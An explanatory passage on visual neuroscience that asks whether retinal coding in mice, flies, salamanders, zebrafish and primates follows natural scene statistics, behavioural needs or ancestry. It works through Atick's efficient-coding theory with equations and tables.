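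The match between types isn't perfect. Three bipolar types in the laboratory mouse each correspond to two types in the striped mouse, so some types may have split since the species separated. The researchers had no recordings from the striped mouse's ganglion cells, so they labelled each cell ON, OFF or ON-OFF according to its genetic match in the laboratory mouse, but cells with similar genes can respond differently.

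The differences are probably inherited. Both species lived indoors with 12 hours of light a day, and the striped mice were tenth-generation descendants of wild animals. Their visual experience still differed somewhat, because a nocturnal mouse sleeps through much of the light period, but that seems unlikely to change the share of cones more than twentyfold.

Why selection favoured these proportions is a separate question. Allen and colleagues suggest several answers:

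- OFF bipolar cells respond faster than ON cells, which could speed up reflexes and sharpen vision.
- Natural scenes contain more dark contrasts than bright ones, and a day-active animal may gain more from detecting them.
- A bird of prey appears as a dark, growing shape against the sky, which OFF cells could help to detect.

The second suggestion concerns input statistics and the third concerns behavioural needs. The researchers measured no natural scenes and fitted no efficient-coding model, so all these suggestions are conjectures, and the study doesn't support either of these two over the other. Testing the second would require recording the scenes each species sees during its active hours and comparing the balance of dark and bright contrasts. If that balance were the same for both species, an excess of dark contrasts could not explain why the striped mouse has more OFF cells.

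The comparison also does not settle the best-known prediction about light and noise, that daytime animals should have stronger surrounds, because clear surrounds were rare in the thalamic recordings from both species and the researchers did not measure them further. The study separates shared ancestry from whatever changed the proportions, but it does not separate the effects of the animals' visual inputs from those of their needs.

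### Fast and slow eyes in flies

With more species, a biologist can check whether a difference recurs in animals with the same habits. Laughlin and Weckström (1993), in *Fast and slow photoreceptors*, studied 20 species of fly, from agile daytime fliers such as hoverflies and blowflies to crane flies, which fly slowly and mostly in the dark. They recorded from photoreceptors, so the results concern the first stage of vision, not the eye's output.

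For most of these species, they measured how well the cells follow rapid changes in light. They averaged the responses to 50 to 200 brief flashes and calculated the corner frequency, the flicker rate at which signal power falls to half. In bright light, it was between 50 and about 105 cycles per second in the fast fliers, but only 16 to 19 in the three crane flies tested. If a fly turns at 100 degrees per second past a row of stems spaced five degrees apart, 20 stems pass each photoreceptor every second. A blowfly's photoreceptors follow this easily, but a crane fly's lose more than half the signal power.

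The difference is much smaller in dim light. After time in near darkness, the fast cells had corner frequencies of 12 to 25 cycles per second and the slow ones 7 to 11. Crane fly cells are slow in daylight because they barely speed up when the light increases.

The mechanism suggests why every fly does not have fast cells. A photoreceptor's membrane stores electric charge, which delays changes in voltage. The delay is described by a time constant τ, and the highest frequency that the membrane passes well is

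f = 1 / (2πτ)

In one crane fly, τ was 11.1 milliseconds in bright light, which gives about 14 cycles per second. In the fast cells, τ was between 0.7 and 1.7 milliseconds, which gives about 94 to 227 cycles per second. Fast cells have a short τ because their potassium channels stay open while the light lasts, so charge leaks away quickly. *Non-inactivating voltage-activated K+ conductances can increase photoreceptor signaling bandwidth*, a later modelling study of blowfly and cockroach photoreceptors, supports this role for the channels. The cell must use a lot of energy to pump the leaked ions back. In crane flies, most of the potassium channels close again within a fraction of a second, which saves energy but leaves the cell slow.

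Laughlin and Weckström argue that a crane fly would gain little from spending the extra energy that fast photoreceptors need. It turns slowly, so few fast changes in light reach its eyes, and in dim light the fast part of the signal is mostly noise. This is an efficient-coding argument, but the inputs depend on how the animal flies as well as where it lives. Laughlin and Weckström did not measure those inputs. They also caught most of the flies in the wild, so the study does not rule out an effect of the light in which each fly grew up.

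Ancestry is a more serious problem. All the slow cells came from crane flies, which belong to one old branch of the fly family tree. If their common ancestor had slow photoreceptors for some unrelated reason, every crane fly would have inherited them, so several slow species may amount to only one independent case. Laughlin and Weckström raise this objection themselves and give three replies:

1. Flies of the family Bibionidae, another old branch, have faster cells with the long-lasting potassium current.
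2. The fruit fly *Drosophila* belongs to a younger branch but flies slowly and prefers dim light. Its photoreceptors have potassium currents that shut off quickly, like those of crane flies.
3. Ants and bees show the same pattern. Two slow-moving nocturnal ants have slow photoreceptors, while a fast daytime ant and three bees have fast ones.

These replies make the objection much weaker because they suggest that slow cells evolved more than once. Laughlin and Weckström accept that they cannot dismiss it completely without recordings from nocturnal flies on younger branches. They also report an awkward exception, a flightless parasite of swifts whose photoreceptors have the properties of fast cells. Its eye was too small for them to measure the corner frequency in bright light.

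The later study *Electrophysiological adaptations of insect photoreceptors and their elementary responses* extends the contrast beyond flies. It compares ten insect species and describes two specialisations, one for fast flight in daylight and one for vision in near darkness. Both are associated with an enlarged light-sensitive part of the photoreceptor, so anatomy alone may not show which kind of light an eye evolved to use.

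### Males and females of the same fly

The 1993 study's best control for ancestry is a comparison between males and females of one species, *Bibio markii*. Males gather in swarms and compete to catch females, which they spot and track with a greatly enlarged upper eye. In bright light, photoreceptors in this upper eye had an average corner frequency of 42 cycles per second, compared with 27 in the female's smaller eye.

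The male's upper eye samples the scene about 1.6 times as finely as the female's eye, and its photoreceptors are faster by a similar factor, a little over 1.5. This match makes sense for an animal that tracks moving targets, because finer sampling is of little use if movement blurs the image.

The male's need to catch a mate can explain the difference between the sexes, but ancestry and habitat cannot, because males and females share both. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence that behavioural needs shape the cells than the comparison between species is, although chasing also changes how fast images move across the male's eye. The evidence comes from only nine male cells and four female cells, and the lamp produced little of the short-wavelength light to which the male cells respond best. Laughlin and Weckström point out that this lack of short-wavelength light may have made the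 male cells seem slower than they are, in which case the real difference is larger.

### The sky and the ground in one retina

Scenes differ from top to bottom as well as from place to place. Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues used the vertical difference to test efficient coding within the mouse retina in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* (2023). They started with photographs taken from a mouse's height in ultraviolet and green light, the two bands in which mouse cones are most sensitive. To simulate a horizon, they joined upward and downward views chosen at random. The light signal was weak near the ground and strong in the sky, with an abrupt change at the horizon. If photoreceptor noise is uniform across the retina, the signal-to-noise ratio follows the same pattern.

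Their model finds the receptive field that transmits the scene with the least activity. It minimises

L = average of |r| + λ·Σ φᵢ²·dᵢ

Here r is the cell's response, φᵢ is the weight that the receptive field gives to pixel i, and dᵢ is the squared distance of that pixel from the strongest one. The first term penalises activity, and the second keeps the receptive field compact, with λ setting the strength of that penalty. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights, because otherwise the penalties would be smallest for a cell that never responds. Without the second term, the best receptive field responds to edges at a particular angle and has no round centre and surround.

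Noise weakens the best surround, as in Atick's filter, and a smaller calculation shows that uneven noise should also make it lopsided. Suppose a cell predicts the brightness at its centre from two neighbouring points, one above and one below, and subtracts the prediction. All three points have the same true brightness, with a variance of 1, but each neighbour's signal also contains noise. The best prediction gives more weight to the less noisy neighbour:

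weight = (1/noise of that neighbour) / (1 + 1/noise above + 1/noise below)

| Where the cell looks | Noise above | Noise below | Weight above | Weight below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Horizon | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Ground | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The cell that looks at the sky subtracts the most, the cell that looks at the ground subtracts the least, and the cell at the horizon relies mainly on the point above. The full model gave three predictions:

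1. Surrounds should become stronger, relative to centres, from the ground to the sky.
2. Centres should become smaller in the same direction.
3. At the horizon, the upper half of the surround should be much stronger than the lower half.

The model made the same predictions from ultraviolet images, green images and the two combined, as well as from photographs of the African savanna. It could predict only the direction of each change, not its size, because Gupta and colleagues did not measure the noise in mouse photoreceptors.

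### Thousands of receptive fields

To test the predictions, Gupta and colleagues needed receptive fields from a large part of the same retina. They gave ganglion cells a protein that glows red when the cell is active, so they could record from a wide area with a microscope while showing the retina ultraviolet patterns. The patterns were random squares that shifted slightly at every step to reveal finer detail. They obtained 31,135 receptive fields from 11 retinas.

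All three predictions held. Cells that view the ground had almost no surround, and surrounds became stronger and centres smaller towards the part of the retina that views the sky. A narrow streak of cells between these regions had surrounds that were much stronger on the side that views the sky. When the researchers converted positions on the retina into directions in the visual field, the middle of this streak coincided with the horizon.

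The average brightness of a natural scene changes much less from side to side than from top to bottom. The three properties followed the same pattern, varying strongly with height but hardly at all with horizontal position. A general difference between the centre and the edge of the retina would have shown up in both directions.

The mixture of cell types could still explain the pattern, because the average would change if the lower retina contained more types with strong surrounds, even if no type itself changed. The researchers therefore sorted the cells into ten groups by the timing of their responses, and found all three trends in every group. This makes the mixture an unlikely explanation but does not rule it out, because several groups contained more than one type. The method also labelled only about 40% of ganglion cells and missed most alpha cells.

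The result held in awake animals too. In three mice, the researchers recorded from the ends of ganglion cell fibres in the superior colliculus and obtained about 10,000 receptive fields. Surrounds again became stronger and centres smaller from the ground to the sky. Surrounds were also asymmetric, but over a large part of the visual field instead of in a narrow streak. Gupta and colleagues argue that this also fits the theory, because brightness continues to change above the horizon. But if the theory fits both a narrow streak and a broad region, its prediction about asymmetry is less precise than it first seemed.

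### What the pigments explain

Mouse cones contain more ultraviolet-sensitive pigment in the lower retina, which views the sky, than in the upper retina. The recording conditions for the isolated retinas saturated the rods and the green-sensitive cone pathway, so cells in the upper retina may have seemed to lack surrounds partly because the patterns drove their cones weakly. The asymmetric streak lies where the pigment changes over. A cell there has more ultraviolet-sensitive cones on one side of its surround than on the other, which could produce the asymmetry without special wiring.

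Gupta and colleagues regard the pigment gradient as part of the mechanism rather than a competing explanation. The results from awake mice, whose rods and green-sensitive pathway still worked, partly support this view, since the broad asymmetry suggests that the pigment is not the only cause. Gupta (2024), in *Visual Adaptations to Natural Statistics*, points to horizontal cells as another cause. These cells, which may supply much of the surround, are sparser and spread more widely in the upper retina, so they should produce weaker and more diffuse surrounds there.

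If the pigment gradient helps to produce the pattern, we also need to know why the gradient exists. Abballe and Asari (2022), in *Natural image statistics for mouse vision*, tested whether efficient coding explains it. They had taken the photographs that Gupta and colleagues later used, a set of 232 ultraviolet and green pairs from the Italian countryside. They compared two properties of the images:

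- In upward views, local contrast was higher in ultraviolet than in green, and in downward views it was lower. An efficient retina should use its more sensitive cones where contrasts are weak, and the ultraviolet-sensitive cones are the more sensitive ones. They should therefore look at the ground, but most of them look at the sky.
- In upward views, neighbouring points were more alike in ultraviolet than in green, and in downward views they were less alike. Fewer cones are needed where neighbours are alike, so this also predicts fewer ultraviolet-sensitive cones looking at the sky.

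Abballe and Asari conclude that the cone layout is not optimal for transmitting information, and that behavioural needs must help explain it. For instance, having more ultraviolet-sensitive cones facing upwards might help a mouse notice a distant bird.

The same photographs therefore support efficient coding in one study and count against it in the other. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they address different questions. Gupta and colleagues took the cones' signals as given and asked how ganglion cells should combine them. Their predictions depend on the sky being brighter than the ground. Abballe and Asari asked where each kind of cone should be, and they removed that difference by rescaling every image to the same range of brightness before comparing them. Still, if behavioural needs shaped the pigment gradient and the gradient helps to shape receptive fields,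 input statistics cannot fully explain the match.

Both studies use photographs of daytime scenes, which is a problem because mice are mainly active at night. Gupta and colleagues note that the difference in brightness between sky and ground shrinks at dusk and dawn, and that efficient coding would then predict more uniform receptive fields. The theory therefore matches the mouse retina best under daytime conditions.

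### Scenes or predators

The need to detect predators could explain some of the same results. In his thesis, Gupta notes that small centres and strong surrounds should give mice sharper vision overhead, where they must spot birds of prey. The first two predictions therefore do little to distinguish the effects of input statistics from those of behavioural needs. The asymmetry at the horizon is more informative, because seeing birds does not obviously require a surround that is stronger on one side. However, the pigment gradient could produce this asymmetry more easily than the other results.

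The study separates visual position from ancestry and wiring limits. All the cells in one retina share the same genome, optic nerve and brain, so none of these can by itself explain why receptive fields differ between top and bottom. But genes can still build such a difference into a growing eye, and Abballe and Asari mention that the cone layout may be just a result of how the retina develops.

### Whether the pattern is inherited

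Short-term adaptation does not explain the pattern in the isolated retinas. All parts of each retina received the same average light during the recording, yet their receptive fields differed. Either the mice inherited the pattern or their eyes acquired it as they grew up.

The thesis states that the pattern "likely evolved" to cope with the difference in brightness between sky and ground. This is an inference from the match between model and retina, because neither the thesis nor the 2023 paper reports a test on mice raised in different light. The mice were laboratory-bred and lived indoors, so they had probably never seen a natural horizon. That makes inheritance more likely, but laboratory rooms usually have ceiling lights, so a young mouse could still have learned that light comes from above.

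Raising mice in cages lit from below would help to show whether experience of brighter light above causes the usual arrangement of their receptive fields. If the arrangement stayed the same, that experience could not be the cause. If it weakened or reversed, input statistics would have shaped the retina during the animal's life, which resembles the training of an artificial network more closely than evolution does.

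Comparing related species would test the evolutionary explanation. Gupta and colleagues point out that dense forest hides the horizon and reduces the brightness difference between above and below, and that the forest mice studied so far have evenly distributed cone pigments. This is what we would expect if input statistics shape the retina. However, the evidence concerns pigments, not receptive fields, and Abballe and Asari note that some species in the laboratory mouse's genus also lack the pigment gradient despite behaving similarly.

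Other mammals make the pattern harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues list the European mole and the cururo, a burrowing rodent from Chile, among the species with more ultraviolet- or blue-sensitive pigment in the lower retina. Both spend most of their lives underground, so they see little of the sky. They may have inherited the gradient from ancestors that lived on the surface, or it may be a by-product of how mammalian eyes develop.

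## Whether colour channels follow scenes, receptors or tasks

Two species may code colour differently because their habitats contain different colours, because their cones contain different pigments, or because they use colour for different tasks. In *Understanding Retinal Color Coding from First Principles*, Atick, Li and Redlich (1992) sought to derive retinal colour coding from the same efficient coding principles as spatial coding. In their theory, the correlation between two types of cone largely accounts for the difference in colour coding between goldfish and primates.

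### Single and double opponency

Goldfish and macaques both have cones loosely called red and green, after the part of the spectrum to which each is most sensitive. The macaque's most common ganglion cells are single-opponent, meaning that one type of cone dominates the centre of the receptive field and the other dominates the surround. Red light on the centre might excite such a cell, while green light on the surround inhibits it. Goldfish have double-opponent cells, in which both types of cone act on both parts of the field. Red light might excite such a cell when it falls on the centre and inhibit it when it falls on the surround, while green light does the opposite.

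When a whole wall changes from green to red, the single-opponent cell fires more, but the double-opponent cell hardly responds because the signals from its centre and surround cancel. A red berry in front of a green leaf excites the double-opponent cell through both the red light on its centre and the green light on its surround.

### From one correlation to two kinds of cell

Atick sets out the derivation in his review. Let R and G be the signals of the red and green cones at one point, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. If r is 1, the two signals always rise and fall together. If r is 0, neither helps to predict the other. The retina can recode them as a sum, which mostly signals brightness, and a difference, which signals colour:

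variance of (G + R)/√2 = (1 + 1 + 2r)/2 = 1 + r

variance of (G − R)/√2 = (1 + 1 − 2r)/2 = 1 − r

The sum and difference of G and R are uncorrelated, because their covariance is half the difference between the variances of G and R, and those variances are equal. Taking the sum and difference removes the redundancy between cone types, and whitening can then remove the redundancy between neighbouring points.

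Noise is equally strong in both channels, so the channel with the smaller variance has the lower signal-to-noise ratio. In the earlier calculation for a single type of cone, whitening stopped helping at the spatial frequency where signal and noise were equal. With two types, that frequency is √(1 + r) times as high for the sum and √(1 − r) times as high for the difference. The table uses Atick's values of r and assumes that the frequency for a single type of cone is 10 cycles per degree.

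| | Goldfish, r = 0.2 | Primate, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the sum | 1.2 | 1.85 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Variance of the sum ÷ variance of the difference | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Limit for the sum, cycles per degree | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Limit for the difference, cycles per degree | 8.9 | 3.9 |

In the goldfish, the sum and difference channels both carry a good signal, and the best filter for each is band-pass, with a centre and an opposed surround. Applying this filter to the sum gives an ordinary centre-surround cell that ignores colour, while applying it to the difference gives a double-opponent cell, which subtracts the surround's colour signal from the centre's.

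In the primate, the sum is strong, but noise hides all but the coarsest patterns in the difference. The best filter for the difference is therefore low-pass, averaging over an area with no opposed surround. If the retina sent the two channels along separate fibres, the fibres for the difference would carry little information. Atick also requires all fibres to carry equally good signals, which the retina can achieve by mixing the channels. One cell sends the filtered sum plus the filtered difference, and another sends the filtered sum minus the filtered difference. These outputs remain uncorrelated because whitening has given the two channels equal power.

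The following weights are invented, but they show how mixing produces single opponency. The difference here is red minus green.

| Signal | Red, centre | Green, centre | Red, surround | Green, surround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish difference (band-pass) | +1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Primate sum (band-pass) | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Primate difference (low-pass) | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
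| Primate cell: sum plus difference | +1.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Primate cell: sum minus difference | +0.3 | +1.7 | −1.0 | 0 |

One of the two mixed cells has a mostly red centre with a green surround, and the other has a mostly green centre with a red surround. These match the two most common types of ON ganglion cell in primates.

The theory also predicts that such a cell changes its role with the size of the pattern. In uniform light, the first mixed cell has a total weight of +1.7 for red and −0.7 for green, so it compares the two colours. For very fine patterns, the surround averages out, leaving weights of +1.7 and +0.3, so the cell adds them. Atick regards this switch as a general prediction and cites primate recordings that show it. His filters for the sum and difference also resemble human vision, which is band-pass for brightness patterns and low-pass for colour patterns.

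The correlation between cone signals does not fully explain the difference between the two retinas. A primate retina could remove redundancy by sending brightness and colour separately, and only the requirement that fibres be equally good favours mixing them. To make the centre of the model cell respond to only one type of cone, Atick also had to let the later noise in the two channels differ by a factor of two. Still, he applies the same requirements to the goldfish, which needs almost no mixing because its two channels are already similar.

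### Where the correlation comes from

Atick did not measure either value of r. He writes that experimenters knew little about these correlations, and that he chose a simple form for them to illustrate the possibilities. He gave goldfish the lower value because the peak sensitivities of their red and green cones are about 90 nanometres apart, compared with about 30 in macaques. Cones with similar pigments absorb much the same light, so their signals should be more alike. *The retinal basis of vertebrate color vision* (Baden and Osorio, 2018) puts the peaks in Old World monkeys at 554 and 565 nanometres, 11 apart. This gap is smaller than the one Atick gives for macaques, but either would mean that the two cones' sensitivities overlap heavily.

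The correlation depends on both the scenes and the cones. Two cones with the same pigment have an r of 1 in any habitat, and any two cones would have an r of 1 in a habitat that contained only shades of grey. Goldfish and macaques could therefore have different correlations even if they looked at the same scene. To separate the two causes, a researcher would calculate r for each animal's cones in both animals' habitats. If r for goldfish cones were about 0.2 in both the forest and the pond, the receptors rather than the scenes would explain the difference between the species.

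Cone spacing can be a misleading guide to how strongly cone responses are correlated, as a study of salamanders shows. For *Adaptive Colour Contrast Coding in the Salamander Retina* (2013), Vasserman, Schneidman and Segev recorded 720 light spectra in a nature reserve in Israel, through an opening that limited each reading to roughly the area that one ganglion cell views. They then calculated how the red and blue cones of a tiger salamander would respond. The sensitivities of these cones peak 166 nanometres apart, at 610 and 444, and overlap by less than 5%. The correlation between their responses was r = 0.84, almost the same as Atick's value for primates, although spacing alone would predict a value even lower than his for goldfish.

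Shadows and changes in daylight affect all wavelengths at once, which likely explains the high correlation between wavelengths in Vasserman and colleagues' readings. They took the readings between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. over four days, so changes in the light probably raised the correlation above what an animal would encounter within one scene. The readings also come from a reserve that is home to a different species, the fire salamander, and they don't cover light under water. The goldfish's r could still be low, but Atick's argument from cone spacing does not establish that it is.

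The salamander's ganglion cells are another problem for the theory. With a correlation of 0.84, the sum of the two signals has a variance of 1.84 and the difference 0.16, so a salamander should have single-opponent cells like a primate's. Vasserman and colleagues exposed isolated retinas to uniform light in which red and blue flickered independently. Single-opponent cells should respond to the two colours in opposite ways, but only four of the 399 cells they classified did. About 90% responded to dimming in both colours.

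Vasserman and colleagues suggest that salamanders may have less need for opponency because their cones overlap so little in spectral sensitivity. But they also found that the cone signals were strongly correlated despite the small overlap, which weakens this suggestion. A defender of efficient coding could reply that the difference between the cone signals is too weak to be worth sending in the shade where salamanders live, but supporting this would require measuring the noise in their photoreceptors. Rods might also have hidden some opponency, because the light in the experiment did not fully saturate them.

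### Rebalancing red and blue within seconds

Vasserman and colleagues used the same recordings to test whether a retina adjusts its colour coding to the current scene. They kept the average brightness of each colour constant, but every 100 seconds they switched which colour varied more, with 24% contrast in one and 12% in the other. After each switch, the cells' firing rates jumped and then drifted part of the way back, with time constants of 5 to 20 seconds.

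To describe how a cell combines the colours, the researchers filtered the red and blue signals, scaled both to the same size, and fitted a weighted sum of the two:

response = N(cos θ × red + sin θ × blue)

Here N is a curve that converts the sum into a firing rate, and the blue weight divided by the red weight is tan θ. The average angle θ was 52 degrees when red varied more and 77 degrees when blue varied more. The researchers interpret this as the retina changing how it weights its colour channels.

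Part of the change comes from the scaling. A cell with constant weights for the unscaled signals would also appear to shift towards whichever colour varied more. The last column shows the result the model would give for a cell that always gave blue 2.6 times the weight of red.

| Red contrast | Blue contrast | Measured blue weight ÷ red weight | Expected with constant weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 12% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
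| 18% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 12% | 24% | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Constant weights therefore explain most of the shift at these contrasts. Vasserman and colleagues noticed this problem and repeated the test with contrasts of up to 60%. The ratio between the unscaled weights then varied from 3.1 to 5.6, which constant weights cannot explain. A model with fixed weights also predicted firing less well than an adaptive one, especially when red contrast was 60% and blue contrast 12%. In that condition, predicted and recorded firing had a correlation of 0.34 for the fixed-weight model and 0.57 for the adaptive one. So there is evidence of rebalancing, but mainly at the higher contrasts.

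The researchers also calculated the angle that would transmit the most information. The best cell would follow only the colour with the higher contrast if the colours were uncorrelated, but would combine both with a correlation like the one in the reserve. The calculated angles came close to the measured ones, though the researchers took the salamander's general bias towards blue from the recordings. Since constant weights fit most of the same measurements, the agreement is weak evidence that natural scenes set the balance. Even if they did, the adjustment would be adaptation rather than an inherited difference.

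### Pigments that follow the light

Atick answers the objection that cones, and not scenes, explain his two cases by arguing that the pigments are themselves adapted to the habitat. Most of the useful light in a forest falls in a narrow band around 550 nanometres, so primates need two closely spaced pigments to tell objects apart within it. He suggests that shallow-water fish need a pigment at much longer wavelengths because light at those wavelengths travels further under water. If so, habitat light shapes the pigments, the pigments help to set r, and r shapes the ganglion cells.

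His account of water is doubtful as a general rule. Clear water absorbs red light more strongly than green, although red light can travel furthest in fresh water that decaying plants have stained brown. But the broader idea that pigments follow the light has a long history. Baden and Osorio trace it to the 1930s, when biologists proposed that the sensitivities of fish match the light around them. They describe several ways in which animals can make such a match:

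- Changes at a few sites in a pigment's gene can move its peak by up to 80 nanometres.
- Some freshwater fish and amphibians replace the light-absorbing part of the pigment with a related molecule, which extends the peak of their red cones to about 620 nanometres. An individual can use this change to follow the seasons or a migration.
- Some species produce more than one pigment in the same cone.
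- Birds and some reptiles have coloured oil droplets in their cones, which filter the light before it reaches the pigment.

Some fish change which pigment genes they use as they grow. Sometimes this change is a response to the surrounding light, and so an effect of inputs during development.

Ancestry limits these adjustments. According to Baden and Osorio, jawless fish had evolved four families of cone pigment by about 500 million years ago, and most mammals retain only two. The red and green cones of goldfish use pigments from two of these families. The red and green pigments of primates belong to the same family, because they arose when the gene for a single long-wavelength pigment duplicated. Changes to the gene can put the peak sensitivity of a pigment in this family anywhere from 490 to 565 nanometres. The red and green cones may therefore be spaced more widely in goldfish than in primates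 partly because of the genes each lineage had available, as well as the light in ponds and forests.

The number of cone types is also only loosely related to the light in an animal's habitat. Animals in dim light or open water tend to have fewer types, and whales and seals have at most one. But Baden and Osorio report that beavers and raccoons, which do not live in the open sea, also have at most one.

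Atick's theory takes the pigments as given, and maximising information does not by itself favour the closely spaced pigments of primates. A normally distributed signal with variance v and noise variance n carries ½ log₂(1 + v/n) bits of information. With n = 0.1, the sum and difference of two cones' signals together carry 3.4 bits when the correlation r between the cones' signals is 0.2, 2.8 bits when r is 0.85, and 2.2 bits when the cones have the same pigment. A second pigment helps, but a more distant one would help more if it caught as much light. The narrow spacing therefore needs another cause, which could be the shortage of other wavelengths in a forest, the limits of the inherited gene, or a task for which closely spaced pigments work well.

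### Opposite patterns in mice and zebrafish

Comparisons within one eye avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can measure the colours that reach each part of the retina. For *Natural environment statistics in the upper and lower visual field* (2021), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues built a camera that records ultraviolet and green light. They filmed close to the ground near mouse tracks, with a 180-degree lens and a mount that kept the horizon level.

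The ultraviolet and green signals were less correlated above the horizon than below it. Kautzky's thesis, which includes the paper she co-authored, gives the variance along the colour-opponent axis as two to five times as high in the upper field as in the lower. In Atick's terms, this corresponds to a two- to fivefold increase in 1 − r. If r were 0.95 below the horizon, for example, it would be between 0.75 and 0.90 above it.

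Qiu and colleagues then trained a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a small number of units. Nothing in this task is specific to mice or to colour. Colour-opponent filters emerged when they trained the network on scenes from the upper visual field. According to the paper's summary, these filters did not emerge from lower-field scenes, but the introduction says only that they were "more likely to emerge" from upper-field scenes, and Kautzky also writes that they emerged more often. The result is therefore best read as a difference in how often the filters emerged.

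The network's structure and task were the same in both cases, so the scenes caused the difference. The experiment is a colour version of the one in which Jun and colleagues altered their training images. The real mouse retina shows the same bias, with stronger colour opponency in its lower half, which views the sky. Kautzky cites behavioural tests in which mice could tell colours apart only in the upper visual field. *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex* reports a similar asymmetry in the cortex, but describes the proposed link to natural scenes as speculation.

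Receptors alone do not obviously predict this pattern. Most cones in the lower retina contain mainly ultraviolet-sensitive pigment, so there is little green signal to compare with the ultraviolet signal. If the balance of cone pigments determined opponency, opponency should be strongest nearer the middle of the retina, where neither pigment dominates. Rods may complicate this argument, because they absorb green light and could supply the missing signal.

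Abballe and Asari's photographs support the measurement of the scenes. In upward views, ultraviolet contrast exceeded green contrast more often than the reverse, while in downward views each was higher about equally often. Their camera covered only about 11 by 7 degrees at a time, so the difference in colour contrast above and below the horizon appears with two very different instruments. Their objection to efficient coding concerns where the cones lie, but the retina can compare cone signals efficiently even if the cones are arranged inefficiently.

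Zebrafish provide a contrast because the colours in their surroundings lie in the opposite direction. In *Zebrafish differentially process colour across visual space to match natural scenes*, Zimmermann, Nevala and colleagues (2018) combined measurements of light in the field with recordings from the eyes of living larvae. The field data included 31 underwater photographs, some from zebrafish waters in West Bengal. Zimmermann and colleagues separated each photograph into uncorrelated components, the first containing brightness and the others colour. This method extends Atick's sum and difference to more than two channels, and uses correlations from actual scenes instead of assumed ones.

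There was little colour above the animal and much more at and below the horizon. Zimmermann and colleagues recorded from the terminals of bipolar cells, where these cells pass signals to the next stage. Of the 6,565 terminals they scanned, 4,099 gave usable responses, which they sorted into 25 groups, five of them colour-opponent. Circuits that view the region overhead were mostly insensitive to colour, while those that view the horizon and below compared colours, with opponency that matched the main directions in which natural colours varied. The strike zone for catching prey was an exception, with a strong ultraviolet system.

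| | Mouse | Zebrafish larva |
|---|---|---|
| Where natural scenes have most colour contrast | Above the horizon | At and below the horizon |
| Where the retina compares colours most | In the part that views the upper field | In the parts that view the horizon and below |
| Main suggested use | Noticing birds of prey | Judging which objects are near |

The reversal between mice and zebrafish is strong evidence that scenes matter. A shared developmental plan that always put colour circuits in the same half of the retina would explain one species but not the other. Both teams measured the scenes independently of the retina, from roughly the animal's viewpoint. However, the mouse's stronger opponency was already known when Qiu and colleagues made their comparison, so the autoencoder did not predict it. The two species also differ in ancestry, cone types and much else, and these differences could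 contribute to the reversal.

Tasks could produce the same reversal. Qiu and colleagues filmed a drone at twilight, and Bernstein Network's *Neurobiology* reports that the drone was much easier to detect in ultraviolet than in green. This suggests that ultraviolet vision helps a mouse notice a bird overhead. But a cell can detect a dark shape against an ultraviolet-bright sky without comparing colours, so the drone test explains ultraviolet sensitivity better than it explains opponency.

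For zebrafish, *Colourfulness as a possible measure of object proximity* proposes that colourful things are likely to be close. Water absorbs and scatters light, so colours fade with distance. A larva could use colour-opponent cells to find nearby plants or obstacles, most of which lie beside or below it. This task relies on how colour varies with distance in the scenes, so confirming that larvae use colour this way would not rule out input statistics. A stronger test would be to make distant objects more colourful than near ones in an artificial scene and check whether larvae misjudge which are close.

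The fish's ganglion cells preserve much of this colour information. About half of them are colour-opponent, according to *Zebrafish Retinal Ganglion Cells Asymmetrically Encode Spectral and Temporal Information*, compared with 1% in the salamander recordings. Both species have widely spaced cone pigments, so spacing alone cannot explain the difference. However, the two studies used different lights and recording methods.

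### Fruit, forest light and three types of cone

Old World monkeys and apes have three types of cone, while most mammals have two. The most common explanation is that the extra type helps them find ripe fruit among leaves. Baden and Osorio trace the link between food and colour vision to Wallace, who in 1879 compared the colours of the foods that different animals eat. He observed that, among mammals, only primates have "tolerably perfect" colour vision.

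When a fruit is as bright as the leaves, only the difference between the red and green cone signals reveals it. With Atick's correlation of 0.85 between those signals, the difference accounts for 0.15 of a total variance of 2, or 7.5%. A code that treated all variation as equally important would give the difference a small share, but a monkey that depends on fruit has reason to value it more.

The retina offers indirect evidence that red-green vision was useful. Baden and Osorio note that parasol cells combine red and green cones into a brightness signal. Differences between the two pigments do not improve this signal and may corrupt it, since a change of colour can look like a change of brightness. Natural selection is unlikely to maintain a separate pigment with this drawback unless it also brings some benefit. That benefit could be finding fruit, or any other task that requires telling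 reddish things from green ones, such as picking young leaves or noticing a flushed face.

Atick's statistical account explains why both pigments lie near the wavelengths common in forests, and it predicts single-opponent cells and the low-pass character of human colour vision. However, the wiring of the retina suggests a simpler explanation for the single-opponent cells, which may result from connections that don't select for cone type. In *Colour coding in the primate retina* (2003), Dacey and Packer thought that separating red and green signals between centre and surround implied complex, cone-specific wiring, and called its basis mysterious. Fifteen years later, Baden and Osorio described the wiring as largely non-selective and the arrangement of red and green cones as random.

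Random wiring can still produce opponency if the centre contains only one cone, as it often does in midget cells near the fovea. Suppose that cone is red and has a weight of 1, and the surround subtracts input from red and green cones equally, with a total weight of 0.8. In uniform light, the cell's weight is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 for red and −0.4 for green, so it is opponent even though its wiring does not select cones by colour. Baden and Osorio suggest that midget cells probably evolved for sharp vision. A primate with such cells would have gained red-green opponency as soon as its cones contained two long-wavelength pigments, without any change in retinal anatomy.

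Recordings further from the fovea can distinguish random wiring from selective wiring. A receptive field centre that draws at random on ten cones will usually contain similar numbers of red and green cones, so red-green opponency should be weak, although selective wiring could keep it strong.

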